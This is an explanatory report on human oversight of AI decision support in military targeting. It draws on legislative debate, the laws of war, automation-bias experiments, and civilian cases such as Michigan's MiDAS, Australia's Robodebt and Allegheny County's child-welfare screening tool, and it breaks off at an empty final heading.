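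The proposed Senate rules could cover decision support systems, which Directive 3000.09 does not. Bill text published by the U.S. Congress would make humans ultimately responsible for "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. NOTUS reports that the committee's bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used many AI decision support systems to plan strikes in the Iran war and that Congress now wanted "some kind of governance around those too".

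The draft doesn't explain what the required judgment would look like in practice, according to NOTUS. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the Senate's efforts but argue that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

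The bill then stalled on July 14, when a motion to take it up, which needed 60 votes, failed by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also had a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from the two bills. The committee's announcement does not cover what happened to the AI provisions. The provisions in the June draft will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in a text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

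### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war already cover decision support, because the duty falls on people, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds all states, and the Pentagon's law of war manual requires feasible precautions.

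"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. If the warehouse has stood in the same place for years and a new satellite image would take an hour to obtain, waiting for the image is clearly feasible. An officer who instead approves the strike based on a 91 percent confidence score has probably not done everything feasible. An officer facing a missile launcher that is about to fire can do much less and still comply.

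Better software ought to raise the standard. If Maven can fetch that new image in ten seconds, then looking at it becomes feasible for almost every target. A commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets, and the duty to verify favors more careful checks. The duty is less clear when the commander has created the time pressure. A commander who plans a thousand strikes for a single day might say that a longer look at each target was not feasible with the staff available. A critic could reply that the commander was free to plan fewer strikes. Article 57 doesn't settle this question, which may be the most important legal question that fast targeting raises.

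*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes supporters' claim that AI's faster processing and pattern recognition could reduce human error and spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision support can weaken the judgment on which legal compliance depends. It cites automation bias, models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and the use of statistical guesses where the law calls for a qualitative assessment. Human Rights Watch fears that the standard of protection will slip as states get used to treating probabilities as legal conclusions. A model might well find a truck more reliably than a tired analyst does, but its confidence score doesn't establish whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

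The European Union's AI Act has a much more detailed rule on human oversight, but Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. For the high-risk systems the Act does cover, Article 14 requires makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should stay aware of the danger of automation bias. A European government would therefore have to meet more explicit safeguards when it uses AI to screen welfare claims than when it uses a purely military system to consider bombing a house.

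International talks may eventually produce rules on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2013 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Progress has been slow, partly because of disagreement over how to define them, according to Just Security. A group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025. States remain divided over whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. On the usual definitions, these talks would not cover decision support. States discuss that in a separate set of UN exchanges on military AI, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its paper.

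### Who answers when the target was wrong?

Suppose the warehouse was a food store, the strike killed twelve people, and the mistake came from a database entry that was two years out of date. The officer who approved the strike believed the entry.

Convicting anyone would be difficult. The main war crime here is intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects, and the officer thought the building held missile fuel. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough, but an honest mistake doesn't meet that standard either. Commanders are criminally liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them, but this requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may not be one here. American military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so the officer or the commander might face discipline if the check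 was careless by their unit's standards. The state can owe reparations for unlawful acts by its forces even if no individual is guilty, although a reasonable mistake may not be unlawful.

None of this is unique to AI, since officers bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps long before it. The claim that AI leaves nobody answerable is more specific. In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that the programmers can't foresee everything such a weapon will do, the commander doesn't control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that blaming any of them would be unfair, so nobody is responsible.

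Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the drones arrive, so the drones search for the individual tanks. If they then attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who thinks Congress acted partly out of concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

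Sparrow's argument is weaker for decision support, because an officer has approved the target and could have refused. It is weaker even for autonomous weapons if commanders can be at fault for using a system they don't understand. But having an officer involved creates the opposite danger, that someone who had little control will be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

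One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had misread the state of the reactor, although an indicator light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open. Elish works from a few accident histories, so the paper can't show how often blame is misplaced, but its account fits the position of the officer in the warehouse case quite well. The approval log contains that officer's name, but not the names of the staff who failed to update the database, the integrator's designers who left the age of the entry off the screen, or the commander who set a pace that allowed 30 seconds per folder.

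### The chain of command and outside review

The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, answer for using AI lawfully. There is a good case for this. Commanders decide how many targets to strike and how many people will check them, so they have the power to fix most of what goes wrong. They can relieve a careless officer the same day, and they have the clearances to see all the evidence. If they could pass the blame to a supplier, they would have less reason to question what it sold them. Horowitz also trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

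Nobody can be held responsible in this way until someone discovers the mistake, and the commander who set the pace would often be the one who decides whether to investigate the results. An armed force has a strong interest in avoiding weapons that misfire near its own troops, but a mislabelled building in another country does it no immediate harm, and nobody on its side may notice. The official's sentence also leaves out the developer and the integrator. The rank-and-file operator, whom it lists first, has the least power of anyone on the list to change the software, the data or the schedule.

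People outside the chain of command have few ways to hold anyone accountable for a mistake. Memorandum 11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and American law bars most suits over combat abroad. Inspectors general and congressional committees can ask questions, but they depend on the military for much of the evidence. Horowitz trusts the military but still thinks Congress could help by passing a law that puts a human at the center of decisions to use force.

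Outside reviewers who know how a strike turned out may be too hard on people who had to decide without that knowledge, and officers who expect a hostile inquiry may write their files to protect themselves. Outside review would also give more people access to secrets. But commanders could still answer for strikes under outside review. The reviewers would be most useful for establishing what happened, and for that they need the kind of record that the Senate committee's draft would require. If the system kept a copy of what was on the screen when the officer approved the strike on the warehouse, an investigator could check whether the date of the database entry was visible.

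## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

In experiments where researchers deliberately give people wrong machine output, people catch anywhere from about a fifth to more than nine in ten of the errors, depending on the task, the people and how the output is presented. The participants were students, pilots, cadets, physicians and members of the public. There seems to be no published experiment in which working targeteers or intelligence analysts check AI output of the kind they handle at work.

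### Automation bias in the flight simulator

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied how people's attention changes when a computer monitors the instruments for them. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An officer makes a commission error by approving a strike on the food store because the software labels it a fuel depot, and an omission error by overlooking the families next door because no alert mentioned them.

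Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a test of both with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half also had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

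Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A machine can therefore improve people's total score while making them much worse at noticing its failures.

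Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there. An officer may likewise honestly misremember what a screen showed, which is another reason to keep a copy of it.

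### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, a 2026 paper on people who label data for AI systems, reports that labelers missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one of the paper's studies, they missed more than half of the targets when these made up a tenth of the items.

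Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced both kinds of error, but it raised that miss rate, because when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority is even more likely to miss it. If three reviewers each independently miss 60 percent of errors, a majority of them will miss 65 percent. If any single objection stopped the strike, only the 22 percent of errors that all three miss would get through, but many more sound strikes would also be stopped.

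Real reviewers may not be independent of each other either. In a second experiment by Skitka, giving participants a partner to help watch the instruments did not reduce omission or commission errors.

### Enemy or friendly?

Two experiments on identifying aircraft come closer to military work. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, helped design both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, and did this ten times. After most decisions, they received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

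Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who trust AI before they know enough to doubt it. These percentages measure how much the advice influenced people, not how many errors they caught, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to trust their first answer.

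Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

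On that measure, the cadets resisted more than nine in ten of the AI's errors. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect a reluctance to change any answer. Cadets switched answers less often than the public did, whatever the advice, and both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. The experiment also could not test omission errors. Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and call for similar work with serving officers.

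Participants did far worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two simulations of drone strikes, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent.

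The difference in the evidence available to participants probably explains much of the gap between the two results. Kahn and colleagues' participants could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. Although Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to resemble real target identification, it shows what can happen when a reviewer has authority and unlimited time but nothing to check the machine's answer against.

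Some of the laboratory evidence may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker where experts did work that matched their jobs. Expertise is not complete protection, though: very experienced radiologists in one experiment went from 82 percent correct to 46 percent when the advice was wrong, and inexperienced ones from 80 to 20, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

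### Does a person plus a machine beat the machine?

A reviewer can catch errors and still make the overall result worse by rejecting too much good output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that they could be compared across tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23.

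The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

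The pattern has continued with generative AI. The same team's update, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyze 420 newer papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

These averages don't show that armies should remove the reviewer. They mix different tasks, and accuracy scores usually count every mistake equally. Rejecting a sound strike on a warehouse may delay an operation by a few hours, whereas approving a wrong one may kill a dozen people, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having. Wrongly rejecting the machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian,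 according to Kahn and colleagues.

### Professionals checking language models

The most detailed recent experiment with professionals comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone. The physicians then saw a language model's answers, with extracts from the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

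When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 percent of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, an analyst who reads a summary with links to three intelligence reports is in much the same situation. Citations are useful evidence, since the model was right far more often when its sources supported it, but they also make its remaining errors more persuasive.

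*EduPanel* (2026) reports both a catch rate and a false alarm rate for the same people, which is rarer. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors but only 29 percent of the smallest. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognized that the AI's were wrong, which matters for targeting because a reviewer's doubts can protect people only if they change the decision.

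Reviewers may not realize how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident but overlooked defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. An officer who confirms that every field in a target folder has an entry is running the same kind of generic check.

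### What improved the checking, and what didn't

Some forms of **training** help. Skitka compared three kinds. Students taught that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones, and those taught that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Students taught about automation bias and both types of error followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction did not help either. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military training, but cadets differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause.

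AI explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but the team calls this finding exploratory. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested explanations written by a language model for predictions of people's incomes and of whether offenders would reoffend. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or how often people accepted wrong predictions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that explanations can do harm. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its judgment with its evidence and reasoning roughly halved their odds of being right, compared with giving them no help.

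**Confidence scores** made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw a wrong judgment with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters. However, people can make good use of more general information about reliability. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, though comparable members of the public hardly responded to the description. An officer can't learn the system's record from a confidence score for one warehouse.

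Sterz and colleagues discuss having reviewers make a first judgment without the machine, as a remedy for seeing its output too early. Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook and colleagues, and Chanda and colleagues all required this step, but none included a group that saw the advice first, so their results don't show how much it helped. Holbrook and colleagues' results do show that a first judgment is not enough when the reviewer can't return to the evidence. The closest test may be in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters who received help without the AI's judgment did not do significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. A first judgment also leaves a record of how often the machine changes a reviewer's mind.

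The wording of a **prompt to think** matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people using AI to help them write. They missed the fewest AI errors when the prompt drew attention to the assumptions behind the AI's plan, and the most when it used "what if" questions. An armed force would need to test its own prompts before relying on them.

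### A thousand recommendations

To illustrate these rates with invented numbers, suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and also rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. The developer then improves the software so that only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 30 percent of them.

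| | Original software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 30 | 3 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 7 |
| Sound recommendations the reviewer rejects | 95 | 99 |
| Sound ones rejected for each error caught | about 3 | 33 |

The better software is safer, since 7 errors pass instead of 20. But the reviewer now removes only 3 errors instead of 30, and rejects 33 sound targets for each error removed. A commander might reasonably start to see the reviewer as an obstacle. If the catch rate had stayed at 60 percent, only 4 errors would have passed. Even the 60 percent rate may be too high, and at the 44 percent rate from *EduPanel*, 28 of the original 50 errors would pass instead of 20.

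A better machine can make its reviewer less useful, partly because its errors are rarer. People also check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because improvements tend to remove the obvious ones first. And a reviewer who is worse at the task than the machine has less basis for knowing when to overrule it, as with the fake hotel reviews.

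The number of errors that get through depends on two things, the chance that the machine is wrong and the chance that the human misses the error given that the machine has made it:

*share of errors that pass = machine's error rate × human's miss rate when the machine is wrong*

Testing people and machines separately can badly underestimate how many errors they will miss together. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid missed 6 of 100 events, and students working without it missed 3 percent of those six. If their failures were independent, students with the aid would have missed about 0.18 of the six events on average. They missed 2.44, or 41 percent, which is more than 13 times as many. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls such correlated failures the most dangerous kind and argues for measuring how well people and AI detect errors together. For targeting, that means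 testing officers with the software they use, on cases where the software is wrong.

### Minutes per target

The experiments on aircraft gave people seconds to assess a simple picture. How long would officers have for a target folder? Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and can process 5,000 with them. She also describes a gradual loss of the ability to verify or cross-check.

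Keeping 20 reviewers on duty at all times would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. With that staff, one reviewer could spend about 29 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than 6 minutes at 5,000 a day. These figures assume that reviewers do nothing else and that every target Maven processes needs a full review. Actual strikes are fewer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign. That averages about 340 a day, which would allow about 84 minutes each with the same staff.

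Rejected targets take time too. At 5,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers in the first version of the example would reject 625, including 475 sound ones. Spending an hour on a second review of each of the 625 would occupy 26 people around the clock, more than the original 20 reviewers. Without those people, the easiest way to clear the queue is to reject fewer recommendations.

Supporters of faster software can answer that speed frees people for the hard cases. If analysts spent nearly all their time assembling data, as Drew Cukor recalled, a machine that does this leaves them far more time for judgment. There is some experimental support for this argument. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this finding was also exploratory. Choosing the right cases for people to review can also save a lot of labor. *Dependable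 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems with almost identical accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 30 percent of one system's work and 39 percent of the other's.

However, people don't necessarily use the time they save to check the machine's work more carefully. Skitka's students did no better at the joystick task with the aid than without it, and found the work just as difficult. That was a simple simulation, and a language model that reads hundreds of documents should save much more effort. But a commander can use that time to work on more targets instead of checking each one more carefully.

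Sorting the hard cases from the easy ones is also difficult. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received the 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the sorting did find weaknesses. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. People should therefore probably receive hard cases without the machine's answer. This kind of sorting would not send them the errors that the model makes with high confidence. An outdated database entry does not lower the software's confidence, so the food store would probably have counted as an easy case.

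## What happened when civilian institutions relied on human reviewers?

Benefits agencies, courts and hospitals have relied on people to check software for years, with real consequences, whereas experiments last an hour or two and a missed error harms no one. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands together wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of fraud or of owing money. Child-welfare staff in Pittsburgh and radiologists in Sweden did much better, although their software also made mistakes.

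### Three benefits agencies

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how it worked. MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have earned money in March as well. The person then received a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within two weeks was guilty of fraud by default, as was anyone who ticked "I needed the money", even if they had also denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment,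 and the agency took it from tax refunds and wages.

Agency staff did part of this work. They could carry out any stage, including the finding of fraud, except generating the questionnaire, but they applied the same if-then rules as the software. A contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings too harsh on claimants. An examiner reviewed the file of one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, and opened the investigation in May 2014. Cahoo didn't answer the questionnaire, which the agency had posted to an online account, and a year later the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty.

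Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat.

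People had taken part in nearly 10,000 of the findings that the agency reversed, although the claimants' lawyer Michael Pitt, quoted in the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), blamed the harm on "the use of algorithms instead of people". The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the two groups contained different kinds of cases.

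The investigators' main problem was probably their data. In an interim count of cases that staff handled, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals to averaged wages. An investigator who relied on the averaged figure would have found that it supported the accusation. The officer who checks the warehouse against the same outdated database entry that the software used is in the same position.

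People who appealed were the first to expose the fault. In April 2014, seven months after the launch, an administrative law judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for one finding of fraud, according to Government Technology. The agency kept the system running. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the automatic findings stopped that August. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December that a first, partial review had found the system wrong 93 percent of the time. The agency blames computer errors for about 40,000 false accusations, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The court gave the $20 million settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch.

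Australia made almost the same averaging error on a larger scale, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how, from 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with five-year-old payslips.

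Compliance officers had previously looked into such discrepancies, and the expected savings depended on removing those officers from the process. A royal commission later described the aim as "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement", in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the department calculated debts and sent notices. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received notices. The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*.

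Robodebt lasted more than four years despite early warnings. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly questioned it. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that debts calculated this way were unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the royal commission's count of at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 decisions accepted it. The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor followed them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so each successful appeal looked like an isolated case. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt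 ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling and told the commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions a year.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, also failed to stop the scheme. It investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. Two months later the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

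The Dutch tax authority used a model that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021). A civil servant had to review each high-risk case by hand but received no information about why the score was high (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021). Reviewers who don't know why a case was flagged have no particular claim to test, and they may just search harder for something wrong. There seems to be no published figure for how often these reviewers cleared families the model had flagged.

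The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The software was only part of the cause, since officials also demanded a full year's benefits back over small paperwork mistakes. The model dated from 2013, and a lawyer for the families, a few members of parliament and several journalists worked for years to establish what had happened. Parents on the authority's fraud blacklist couldn't find out why they were there or defend themselves, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database. A parliamentary report in December 2020 found that the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, and the government resigned the following month. In May 2026, a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times.

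### Rules that require a reviewer

A common response to such scandals is to require that a person make or check the decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by adding someone who clicks "approve". Fourteen emphasize that the reviewer is free to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely.

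Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, citing research on automation bias like that in the previous section. He also argues that the policies can do harm by reassuring the public about tools that are too flawed to use, and by shifting blame from the leaders who bought the tools to the staff who operate them.

In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. In another case, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy"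 detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time.

These cases are good evidence that officials use the human reviewer as a defense. Green doesn't establish that the Wisconsin court or the Detroit police would have given up their tools without that defense, which is harder to show. But the concern applies directly to targeting, where officials answer questions about the software by pointing to the person who approves its output.

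Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would also have to approve that justification. The Pentagon could produce the written evidence for Maven in secret, but the public could not review it.

### Judges and call screeners

Many American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Judges often depart from the scores. In the studies that Green cites, they frequently detained people whom the tool had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Supporters had expected the tools to reduce detention sharply, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites one study that found no effect and another that found a much smaller reduction.

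A high rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. But the studies can't fully settle whether the judges were wrong, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Judges may read in the newspaper about someone dangerous they released but never find out that someone they detained was harmless, which probably pushes them toward detention.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' study gives the best evidence from daily work that reviewers can correct a machine. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, using records from welfare, courts and health services. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the case was labeled "mandatory", and a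 call screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries return zeros, so some of the scores shown to staff were wrong.

The researchers recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 cases, some from before the tool arrived, and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent about 30 percent for investigation when the score was correct or too high, but almost 60 percent when it was too low. They had apparently noticed a danger that the score did not reflect. The investigations supported their decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

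Screeners did less well with errors in the other direction. Of the cases wrongly labeled "mandatory," they still sent 57 percent for investigation, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that label. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't measure. Most of the scoring errors were also small. The researchers could only analyze past decisions, so they couldn't test what caused the difference.

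De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners corrected many individual cases. The screeners heard the calls themselves, and they had time to open the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. However, the screeners don't seem to have noticed that the tool itself was faulty. Outside researchers could learn from the fault because the county disclosed it and let them study the records.

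### Radiologists with and without good advice

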